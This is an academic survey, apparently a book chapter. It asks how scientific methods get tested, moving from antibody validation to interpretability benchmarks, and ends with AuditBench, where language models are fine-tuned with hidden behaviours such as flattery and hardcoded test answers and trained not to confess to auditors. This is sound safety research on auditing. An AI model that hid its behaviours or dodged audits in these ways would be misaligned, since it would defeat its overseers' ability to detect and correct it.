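Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch tested whether standard recipes guarantee that everyone does the same thing. They studied the plasmid prep, one of the most ordinary jobs in molecular biology. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own DNA. Genetic engineers put a gene into a plasmid, let bacteria multiply it, and then use a prep to recover the plasmid. In a common version, the researcher breaks the bacteria open with alkali and detergent, then neutralizes the mixture. The long bacterial chromosome tangles and clumps with the debris, while the small rings stay dissolved. A centrifuge then removes the clumps.

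*The sociology of a genetic engineering technique* (Jordan and Lynch, 1992) reports that biologists treated the plasmid prep as settled, although they did it differently from bench to bench and gave different reasons for the steps. The "ritual" in the chapter's subtitle refers to habits that people kept because the prep had worked that way before. A written protocol does not remove this variation. *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology* (Lynch, 2002) describes protocols as instructions that specify ingredients, equipment and the order of steps, but somebody still has to decide what counts as mixing gently. *Instructed actions in, of and as molecular biology* (Lynch and Jordan, 1995) opposes the traditional view that instructions come first and determine the actions that follow.

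The variation does little harm, probably because biologists can check the product of a plasmid prep. They can cut the DNA with enzymes, run it on a gel and see whether pieces of the expected lengths appear. If nothing appears, they do the prep again. Collins's laser builder could likewise test his laser on a slab of concrete. Such variation is more dangerous when a method's only product is a reading that nobody can check separately.

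### Why people stop asking

A method may become a black box because researchers have tested it enough for the uses they make of it. It may also become one because so many papers, grants and products depend on it that questioning it would be too disruptive. The two cases look much alike from outside, since in both people use the method without discussing it.

Fujimura's case contains some of each. Gilbert's student sequenced one strand of the DNA and then the other, which is a real check because each strand determines its partner, but the enthusiasm for oncogenes had other sources. The American National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987. Fujimura concludes that by 1984 researchers were joining the bandwagon mainly because so many others had, when the journal *Science* still called the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancers circumstantial. She was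 told that most of the cell biologists at one conference talk promoting the theory were too awed to judge the difficulties in the data. The theory has since become a standard part of cancer biology, so a method that becomes a black box because researchers depend on it may still be sound.

Rationalists such as Franklin hold that scientists stop arguing when they have good reasons to, and that wide dependence on a method follows from those reasons. They can add that wide dependence also tests the method, because thousands of users would notice if it kept failing. Constructivists answer that people decide how much testing is enough, with limited money and careers to think about. Latour advises against explaining the end of a controversy by what nature turned out to be like, because the parties learned that only by ending it. Havstad's *Forty Years After Laboratory Life* quotes a 1985 passage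 in which Lynch wrote that sociologists could now treat rationality and consensus as matters to observe and describe.

None of this commits constructivists to thinking that methods work only because people agree they do. When a colleague asked Latour whether he believed in reality, he was taken aback and replied that science studies had "added reality to science, not withdrawn any from it" (*Do You Believe in Reality*). Morange (2022) writes in *Experimental Systems in the Co‐Construction of Scientific Knowledge* that Rheinberger wanted his account of experimental systems to strengthen the value of scientific knowledge, and regrets that others have not taken up this ambition.

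Constructivists are right that "enough" is a judgement, but historians can still find out what it was based on. They can check whether anyone had measured error rates before the method spread. They can also ask users why they chose it, and see whether they mention a test that covers their own application. The most telling evidence is how people respond to a bad result. If the method became a black box because it was tested, people should stop using it or restrict it after a failed test, but if it became one because people depend on it, they will mostly carry on. Whether the trust was deserved is a separate question, which outsiders can answer with a new test. The rationalist's argument about thousands of users holds only where users can see failures, as they can with a plasmid prep but often cannot with an interpretability tool adopted too early.

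### Research antibodies

Biologists have collected all these kinds of evidence about research antibodies. Immune systems make antibodies, proteins that bind to particular molecules, and biologists buy them to find a chosen protein in a sample. In a Western blot, the researcher separates a sample's proteins by size, and the antibody marks a band where it binds. In immunoprecipitation, the antibody pulls the protein out of solution, and in immunofluorescence, it makes the protein glow under a microscope. But an antibody that binds the wrong protein also produces a band or a glow.

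Laboratories at first made and tested most antibodies themselves and sent them to colleagues on request, according to *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research* (Kahn, Virk et al., 2024). Companies took over as demand grew, and in about 15 years the number on sale rose from roughly 10,000 to more than six million. Testing did not keep up. *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance* (Ayoubi, Ryan et al., 2023) puts the cost of a rigorous test at $25,000, while most antibodies bring in less than $5,000 in total sales. Buyers trusted the sellers' quality checks. For example, an early report from the Human Protein Atlas, a Swedish project to map all human proteins, states that "we relied on the quality assurance of antibody providers", which Kahn and colleagues find troubling.

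Researchers and journals began to complain in the early 2000s. *Improving the integrity and reproducibility of research that uses antibodies* reports that a 2008 paper linked to the same atlas indicated that more than half of some 20,000 commercial antibodies were unsuitable for staining tissue. *A strong case for third-party testing* (Lund-Johansen, 2023) cites a 2013 study in which only 48% of 3,313 antibodies recommended for Western blots bound the intended protein. It also cites a 2015 estimate that American universities waste over $350 million a year on antibodies that do not work as advertised.

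In 2016 an international working group proposed five "pillars" of antibody validation and encouraged researchers to use as many as they could. Kahn and colleagues list the weaknesses of each.

| Pillar | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Disables or silences the target protein's gene and checks that the signal goes away | Needs cells whose genes one can alter; variant forms of the protein can confuse the result |
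| Orthogonal | Compares the result with a method that uses no antibody | Cannot fully exclude binding to similar proteins |
| Independent antibodies | Compares several antibodies against the same protein | Requires knowing where on the protein each one binds |
| Recombinant | Makes cells produce extra target protein | Success with so much protein can lead to overconfidence |
| Capture and mass spectrometry | Identifies the proteins that the antibody pulls out | Hard to tell the target from proteins attached to it |

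Comparing independent antibodies can also mislead, because companies resell one another's products under new names. A scientist who confirms one antibody with a second may have compared it with itself. The two would then agree even if the antibody were flawed, just as laboratories that share a flaw can agree. Two years after the proposal, *Enhanced validation of antibodies for research applications* (Edfors, Hober and colleagues, 2018) reported that more than 6,000 antibodies had been validated with at least one pillar, but an antibody validated with only one may have passed a weak test.

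YCharOS, short for Antibody Characterization through Open Science, began in 2020 at McGill University in Montreal and built its tests around the genetic pillar. The team tests each antibody on a line of human cells that makes the target protein and on a knockout version, in which gene editing has disabled the gene for that protein. A working antibody should give a signal in the original cells but not in the knockout cells. The knockout cells are an excellent negative control because they differ from the original cells in little except that protein. Where cells cannot live without the gene, the team reduces the protein instead of removing it. The team also tests all the available antibodies for a protein side by side, so that if one fails where others succeed, it can rule out the cells as the cause.

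Ayoubi and colleagues tested 614 antibodies against 65 proteins. The ten manufacturers that supplied the antibodies agreed to the protocols. More than half of the antibodies failed in at least one application. Of the 578 that suppliers recommended for Western blots, 44% bound only their target, 35% bound the target and other proteins, and 21% failed. Of the 293 recommended for immunofluorescence, 39% worked. More than a third of the antibodies that suppliers did not recommend for immunoprecipitation worked for it. For 50 of the 65 proteins, the team found a good Western-blot antibody that makers can produce indefinitely.

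Antibodies that suppliers had validated genetically did better in the tests than those validated by orthogonal methods. Suppliers had used orthogonal methods for most of their immunofluorescence antibodies, and only 38% of those passed the knockout test, compared with 16 of the 20 validated genetically. The gap was much smaller for Western blots, where 80% of the orthogonally validated antibodies and 89% of the genetically validated ones detected the target. A validation pillar that works well for one use may therefore work poorly for another. Recombinant antibodies, which makers produce from a known DNA sequence, did best in every application. Lund-Johansen cautions that a few careful manufacturers may have made most of them, in which case the difference reflects quality control as much as the technology.

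The tests conflicted with the supplier's recommendations for 409 antibodies. Companies withdrew 73 of these from sale, changed the advice for another 153, and had done neither for the remaining 183. They had a reason to keep taking part, since good results are useful in marketing. Abcam's *New method developed to promote best-practice evaluation of research antibodies* reports that about 1,200 antibodies against 120 proteins had been tested so far, and that companies had contributed over $2 million in kind. Cost had discouraged this kind of testing, but pooling the work meant that no single laboratory or seller had to pay for it.

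A constructivist could argue that YCharOS's standards are partly negotiated. The manufacturers choose which antibodies to send, and according to Only Good Antibodies, a partner organization, they also review their data before release and help shape the protocols at monthly meetings. For immunofluorescence, the team chose to count an antibody as successful if its signal was at least 1.5 times as strong in normal cells as in knockout cells. But the knockout cells limit what the parties can negotiate, because a band that looks the same whether or not the cells contain the protein is not evidence of the protein under any protocol.

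Reopening the black box lets us ask why researchers had trusted these antibodies. Ayoubi and colleagues found 548 papers that used one of the tested antibodies for immunofluorescence, and 22% of them relied on an antibody that failed. That casts doubt on many papers, but the other 78% used an antibody that passed, while only 39% of the recommended products passed. Researchers may have been dropping antibodies that gave poor images, which would support the rationalist argument that use is a kind of test. But a few popular antibodies could also account for much of the difference.

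Biddle, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples*, examined the 97 antibodies that had failed every application and found publications for 35 of them. Of the 760 papers whose validation status they could determine, only 120 presented any validation evidence. Researchers may have run tests that they left out of their papers, and an antibody that fails on human cells may still work on mouse tissue. But when the same team surveyed 107 researchers, most of them in Britain, 78% rated previous use in their own laboratory as important in choosing an antibody, and only a third had heard of the five pillars. One focus-group participant said, "So if it's working, then just go ahead with it," where "working" meant giving results good enough for a paper.

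For these antibodies, dependence seems the better explanation. People chose them out of habit or because others had used them, and someone can use an antibody that binds the wrong protein without noticing. Publishing the failures has not fully reversed this. By the time of the analysis, manufacturers had discontinued 16 of the 35, but the other 19 were still on sale.

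## How are interpretability tools tested against known mechanisms?

Nobody writes the procedure that a trained network follows, so researchers have no known answer to check their explanations against. Suppose a researcher reports that a circuit, meaning a small set of a language model's components and the connections between them, produces the model's answers to addition problems. The main evidence is usually that changing activations inside the circuit alters the output as predicted, while changing activations outside it does not. But the result depends on what replaces the original activations, as it does in patching generally, and Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that researchers also define the test in several competing ways.

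A circuit that experts have worked out by hand is a poor substitute for an answer key, because the experts may have missed part of it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, compare the field's position to that of someone inventing a microscope lens who can never point it at a familiar shape. They and others have responded by building networks whose workings they already know. (Other researchers plant whole behaviours in large language models, where they know what the model will do but not which connections do it.)

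### Compiling a program into a network

Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, whose heads move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which compute something at each position separately. Every layer reads from the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position, and adds its results to it. Programmers write for Tracr in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to what these layers can do.

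Lindner and colleagues' main example, `frac_prevs`, computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It has three lines:

1. Mark each position 1 if its letter is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

To compile this, Tracr first draws the program as a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately, turning line 1 into an MLP that acts as a lookup table, and lines 2 and 3 into a single attention head. It assigns these pieces to layers so that each runs after the pieces it depends on, then writes out the weights. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input and the other two hold the marks and the fractions. Because Tracr's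 transformers alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, the finished model has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

The idle layers serve as negative controls. Knowing the mechanism also helps catch a subtler mistake. A probe trained to detect "x" would succeed before the first MLP has run, because the input already encodes the letter at each position, so its accuracy would not show where the program computes the marks.

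Compiled models are much simpler than trained ones. Each variable has its own dimensions, most weights are zero, and RASP cannot express the graded probabilities that language models work with. A tool might do well only because of this simplicity, so Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that failure may not be conclusive either, because some methods might rely on features that only real models have.

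They also tried to make the models more natural by training a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. `frac_prevs` worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. The compressed model had apparently started to store each item's destination as a single number, while the compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible destination. The compiler's notes therefore no longer described exactly how the model sorted.

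### Retraining a network around a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted models with natural-looking weights and known mechanisms. They used a Tracr model as a reference, assigned each of its working parts to a component of a new transformer, and trained the new one to behave like the reference under interchange interventions, which are activation patches taken from a run on another input. For example, one could run `frac_prevs` on x, a, c, x but give the marking component its activations from a, a, c, x. The marks become 0, 0, 0, 1, so the output should be 0, 0, 0, 1/4. Training penalized the new network whenever its output differed from the reference's after the same swap.

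The original form of this training never intervenes on components that have no assigned role, so these can take over part of the computation. When Gupta and colleagues trained models this way and then intervened on the unassigned components, the outputs often changed. Their strict version also swaps activations in these components during training and penalizes any change in the output. They trained each of their 16 main models until it passed every swap of both kinds on validation data.

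In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced attention heads in a network of about 8,000 parameters with short programs, then retrained the network to restore its performance. The network recovered by bypassing the programs. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a model uses the mechanisms they put into it unless they also test for other routes.

InterpBench contains 86 models, nearly all derived from RASP programs. One implements a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The weights of the retrained models are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained models. A circuit-finding method's behavior on ordinary models is also closer to its behavior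 on retrained models than to its behavior on compiled ones.

When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of taking them from another input, components outside the intended circuits affected the output. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but also note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Either way, the intended circuits hold for the type of intervention used in training and may not hold for others.

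Retraining also fails often. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, applied the same procedure to 30 further programs and checked whether each trained model reproduced its program's behaviour on new inputs. Twenty-one failed, one program did not compile in time, and eight passed. The known cases are therefore skewed towards programs that survive retraining, which may be easier to interpret. Tan and colleagues also found that 48 of the existing InterpBench models had the same circuit as one of eight others, once they counted connections as the benchmark does, so an average over the whole collection counts some circuits many times.

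### Scoring a tool

Suppose a model has 100 connections, 10 of which belong to the true circuit. A tool flags 12 connections, 9 of them correctly.

- Recall is the share of true connections that the tool found: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant connections that it flagged: 3 of 90, or 3.3%.
- Precision is the share of flagged connections that are right: 9 of 12, or 75%.

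Precision depends heavily on how rare true connections are. If the model had 1,000 connections and the circuit still had 10, a tool with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag 9 true connections and 33 false ones, so its precision would fall to 21%.

Most tools give each connection a score, and the user chooses the cutoff. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the cutoff changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Like recall and the false-positive rate, the AUROC can look excellent even when precision is poor.

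Tan and colleagues found that methods with a high AUROC can have much lower precision and recall. They used 16 models held out for testing, where the median circuit contains 5.7% of the connections. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, had a median AUROC of 0.979, but its median precision was 0.71 and its median recall 0.56 when it could return no more connections than the true circuit has. EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes), had an AUROC of 0.975 but a precision and recall of 0.58. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC when they drew the curve from ten fixed circuit sizes, and ACDC had the highest when they used every available cutoff.

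Gupta and colleagues used the AUROC to compare five circuit-finding methods. ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), which learns a mask over the network. Earlier comparisons on a few circuits, mostly found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. But the gradients in the retrained models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. This could explain why Subnetwork Probing and a simpler version of EAP-IG, which both rely on gradients, did badly.

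The two methods may therefore have done worse because of a quirk of the test models. Weber similarly suspected that his critics' calibration pulses differed from real gravitational waves. Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in such small models will not be faithful on large ones. That inference is weaker for methods that depend on gradients, because the gradients in the test models are small.

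### Is the explanation of each part right?

The tool in the example missed one true connection, and a recall of 90% does not show whether the circuit could work without that connection. The score also doesn't measure whether someone understands what each part does. Someone could find both working parts of `frac_prevs` and still wrongly report that the attention head counts the x's, when it actually averages the marks.

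Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, test this second step with AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 annotated components. They traced each component back to the RASP program to give it one of five role labels and a short description. For example, in `frac_prevs` the MLP is an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator". The AI agent under test receives the circuit and five input-output examples, and must supply the labels, the descriptions and an account of the whole task.

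Khan and colleagues built an agent that observes a component, forms a hypothesis about it, and writes code to test the hypothesis by intervening. They ran it with four language models.

| Model | Correct role labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
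| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The role labels are the easiest measure to score well on, since 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. The gap between the last two columns matters more. Gemini identified the whole task in 83% of cases but scored only 0.59 on the descriptions of the parts. An agent may be able to guess the task from the five examples without understanding the circuit, so a correct summary is weak evidence that the agent has described the mechanism correctly.

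Two language models graded the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. On a sample of 17 components, the grades agreed substantially with those of human judges. Companies have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. The tasks are small, with an average of 1.94 components per circuit. The stronger of the tested models usually started with hypotheses that fitted the observations, and most of their failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code errors or unresolved hypotheses.

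Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object task because a language model might reproduce the published circuit from memory instead of working it out. But they did test the agent on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a naturally trained model. With Claude, the agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly, and with GPT-5.4 it explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. These explanations were judged against other researchers' analysis, which could itself be incomplete.

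### Known features for sparse autoencoders

Each InterpBench model performs one small task, so it contains too few features to test a sparse autoencoder properly. Researchers instead generate artificial activations based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores many more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. They pick the directions, add up a few of them to make each activation, train an autoencoder on these activations, and check whether its dictionary contains the original directions.

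*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The experimenters gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. Three popular types still recovered almost none of the true features, while reproducing 67–73% of the variance in the activations. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. This is a serious problem for research on real models, where researchers can measure reconstruction directly but can't check the features against the true ones.

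Unlike the synthetic features above, features in a language model are unlikely to be independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore generate larger datasets in which some features tend to occur together and others form hierarchies, as "dog" falls under "animal". Autoencoders trained on these datasets show several faults that researchers had already seen in autoencoders trained on language models, including the gap between reconstruction and feature quality. This is some evidence that the synthetic data resemble data from language models. The paper also reports a new fault in Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which use a more flexible procedure to choose active features. They improved their reconstruction by exploiting the noise that overlapping features create, without learning the true features.

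The standard model in this benchmark has 16,384 known features. One score pairs each learned direction with a true one and averages how closely they line up. Another measures whether a learned feature is active on the same activations as the true feature it best matches. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic data to test the indirect scores by which researchers usually judge autoencoders on real language models, such as how well a few learned features can predict a labelled property. Because the true features are known, researchers can check whether autoencoders with higher indirect scores have better features.

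These tests and the tools they evaluate rely on the same assumption, that a network represents each feature as one direction. If a real network stores some concepts in another form, an autoencoder could pass every synthetic test and still misdescribe the network. Gupta and colleagues mention evidence that some features in language models are circular, which does not fit this assumption.

### Comparing methods on ordinary models

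The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) moves most of the testing to naturally trained models, whose true mechanisms are not known. It uses four, ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B, with about eight billion. It adds a small fifth model, built as in InterpBench, with a known circuit for the indirect-object task. The other tasks are arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Entrants submit their results for scoring on a private test set, so they cannot tune a method to that set.

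In the first track, methods look for circuits. Without an answer key, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness, or how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves:

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is how much higher the model scores the correct answer than the answer that would fit an altered prompt, and "nothing" means every component takes its activations from the altered prompt. A circuit that preserves nothing has an *f* of 0, and one that matches the whole model has an *f* of 1. Plotting *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, gives a curve. The circuit-model distance is the area between this curve and 1, so lower is better. A second measure, the performance ratio, is the area under the curve. It is higher for methods that find the parts that help the model answer correctly.

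A version of EAP-IG did best on average. Its distance was 0.03 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits. It was 0.00 compared with 0.75 on arithmetic in Llama, and 0.22 compared with 0.74 on the hardest science questions.

The methods ranked differently on the model with a known circuit. The winning version of EAP-IG had an AUROC of 0.71, while a simpler relative that replaces activations with their averages had 0.78, despite doing worse in ten of eleven comparisons on the natural models. EAP-IG approximates a slower method, patching every connection individually. That method had the best distance on GPT-2 Small (0.02), but its AUROC on the known circuit was 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that changing connections one at a time misses their combined effects.

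Results from one small model cannot show which ranking is right, but there is a general reason to expect rankings to disagree, because a set of connections can preserve a model's behaviour without being the circuit that normally produces it. Tan and colleagues found that a form of Subnetwork Probing and their own trained graph network matched the true circuits about equally well, with average precisions of 0.51 and 0.49, but the two methods' circuit-model distances were 0.05 and 0.18 respectively.

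The second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. For addition, the proposed variable is the carried 1. Suppose the model is computing 17 + 25, and a researcher replaces what the method identifies as the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method has found the right place, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that have the predicted effect, and the table reports its average over layers.

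| Method | Position of the right answer (Gemma 2 2B) | Continent of a city (Gemma 2 2B) | Carried one (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 44 | 48 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search scored highest, as expected, because it learns its directions from the proposed variable itself. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, the raw dimensions of the activation. The low scores for carrying are harder to interpret because, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, the methods may have failed or the models may add without carrying a one. Weber's critics faced the same ambiguity when their bars recorded nothing, so they injected pulses to test the bars. The equivalent here would be to test the methods on a model known to carry.

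*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition held later in 2025. One team combined the scores of four circuit-finding methods, which raised the performance ratio on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small to 2.43, from 2.30 for the best earlier method. (Ratios above 1 are possible because a circuit can leave out components that work against the right answer.) Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful when the data were resampled. Its distances were among the lowest on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its distance was 0.45, against 0.09 for an older method. In the second track, one team made significant gains with a method that allowed for variables being stored in non-linear form.

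Arad and colleagues list no scores for the new circuit-finding methods on the model with the known circuit. The methods improved on faithfulness, but the paper doesn't test whether they also found more of the true connections.

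## Do results on planted mechanisms carry over to naturally trained models?

Compiled and retrained networks come with an answer key, but nobody puts such networks to work. A researcher who tests a tool on them, or on a language model with a planted behaviour, usually wants to know how the tool will do on a model that developed its mechanisms in ordinary training. The argument from one to the other is short:

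1. The tool finds planted mechanisms.
2. Planted and natural mechanisms look alike to the tool.
3. So the tool will find natural mechanisms.

Experiments can establish the first premise. The argument depends mainly on the second, and further successes on planted cases don't support it, because they would also occur if planted mechanisms were unusually easy to find. The second premise can hold even if planted and natural mechanisms differ in many ways, as long as none of those differences changes the tool's reading. It may therefore hold for one tool and fail for another.

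### Reference materials that do not behave like blood

Laboratory medicine has a precise version of the second premise. Hospitals measure the same substance with machines from different manufacturers, which they check or calibrate with reference materials, such as processed serum containing a known amount of the substance. A reference material is commutable if it behaves in the test like real patient samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, stress that commutability applies to a particular pair of measurement procedures, so the same serum can be commutable for one pair and misleading for another.

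*Comparability of four clinical laboratory measurement methods for GGT*, a study of an enzyme used to check the liver, shows how the test works. The researchers measured serum samples from 25 patients with both a reference method and a routine machine. They plotted one set of results against the other, fitted a line, and drew a band around it in which 95% of further patient samples should fall. Then they measured the reference material with both methods. If its point falls inside the band, the material behaves like patients' samples for that pair of methods. The test doesn't require the true concentration in any patient's sample, because it concerns only the relation between the two methods.

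A material that doesn't behave like patient samples can be badly misleading. Doctors diagnose heart attacks by measuring cardiac troponin I, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* compares several materials across six pairs of assays. Pooled serum left over from patients behaved like patient samples for all six pairs. Preparations of a standard reference material did so for only two, and the samples that a 2013 quality programme had sent out to check laboratories did so for none. The bias of the programme's samples ranged from −83% to 944%, so the highest reading was about ten times what patient samples would predict. A laboratory that adjusted its assay to fit such a sample could have made its patients' results less accurate.

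The World Health Organization's standard for cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can endanger transplant patients, contains virus grown in tissue culture because patients cannot supply enough. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* reports that the standard behaves differently in whole blood. Similarly, interpretability researchers plant behaviours because natural cases with known answers are scarce. The planted model corresponds to the reference material, the naturally trained model to the patient sample, and the interpretability tools to the measurement procedures.

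### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Researchers usually plant a behaviour in a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, and they call the result a model organism. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms to compare tools for finding hidden behaviours. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

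The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. One set of models learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the assistant had shown it. Many of the models then confessed when questioned. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The team therefore trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning, which used only examples of good, unrevealing answers, or a method called KTO, which also penalized confessions. Applying both implanting methods and both kinds of training against confession to 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

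An AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts and did not read the audited model's internals. The most successful of these, which had the audited model continue raw text without chat formatting, reached 58.0%.

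Tools that read or alter internals had mixed results. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent find a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, against 1 of 16 with chat alone, but they added little over the whole collection. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models admitted to faults they did not have. Some of the poor scores were due more to the agent than to the tools. For a model that secretly hardcodes answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might well do better.

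How the team trained the models affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and silenced by supervised fine-tuning, and in 22.2% on models trained on transcripts and silenced by KTO. The table shows how much the five tools that use internals added, on average, to ordinary chat.

| How the behaviour got in | How the model learned to hide it | Change in success rate |
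|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

This table is the part of AuditBench that bears most directly on the transfer argument. The behaviours, the original model, the agent and the tools are the same in every row, and only the training recipe differs. Yet the tools helped the agent under some recipes and hurt it under others. Ordinary training produces behaviours in yet another way, so if a result does not carry over between kinds of planted model, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their recipes best matches how hard future frontier models will be to audit.

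The raw-text tool reached 86.6% on models trained on documents and silenced by supervised fine-tuning, but its gains on transcript-trained models were modest and mostly disappeared after KTO. A model that learned its behaviour from documents will naturally reveal it when asked to write documents, so the score depends partly on whether the tool matches the planting method. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports a similar split for a newer method, which subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change. This method did much better than earlier ones on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained models.

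### Traces of the planting

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning can leave clear traces in a model's activations even on random web text, which is one reason why planted behaviours can be too easy to read. They ran 10,000 passages through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracted the first set of activations from the second at each of the first five token positions, and averaged over the passages to get one vector per position. They decoded these vectors into words with Patchscopes, and also added them to the model's activations to see how its writing changed. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the vectors decoded to words such as "Culinary", and adding them when the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced text about cake.

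An agent with these readings and five exchanges with the model identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 planted models. The best agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cake, the model can reduce its errors slightly by always representing cake. They tested this by restoring the original model's activations along the direction of the difference. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal helps only on the narrow training set. A tool that picks up this signal has detected a by-product of planting the behaviour, and a behaviour that arose in broader training would probably lack it.

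Their remedy was to mix unrelated text into the training data. Even one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces considerably, although in one small Llama model it also weakened the false beliefs. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with the same remedy. It mixed in equal amounts of unrelated data and compared eight pairs of models using activation oracles. Accuracy fell substantially in two pairs, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four.

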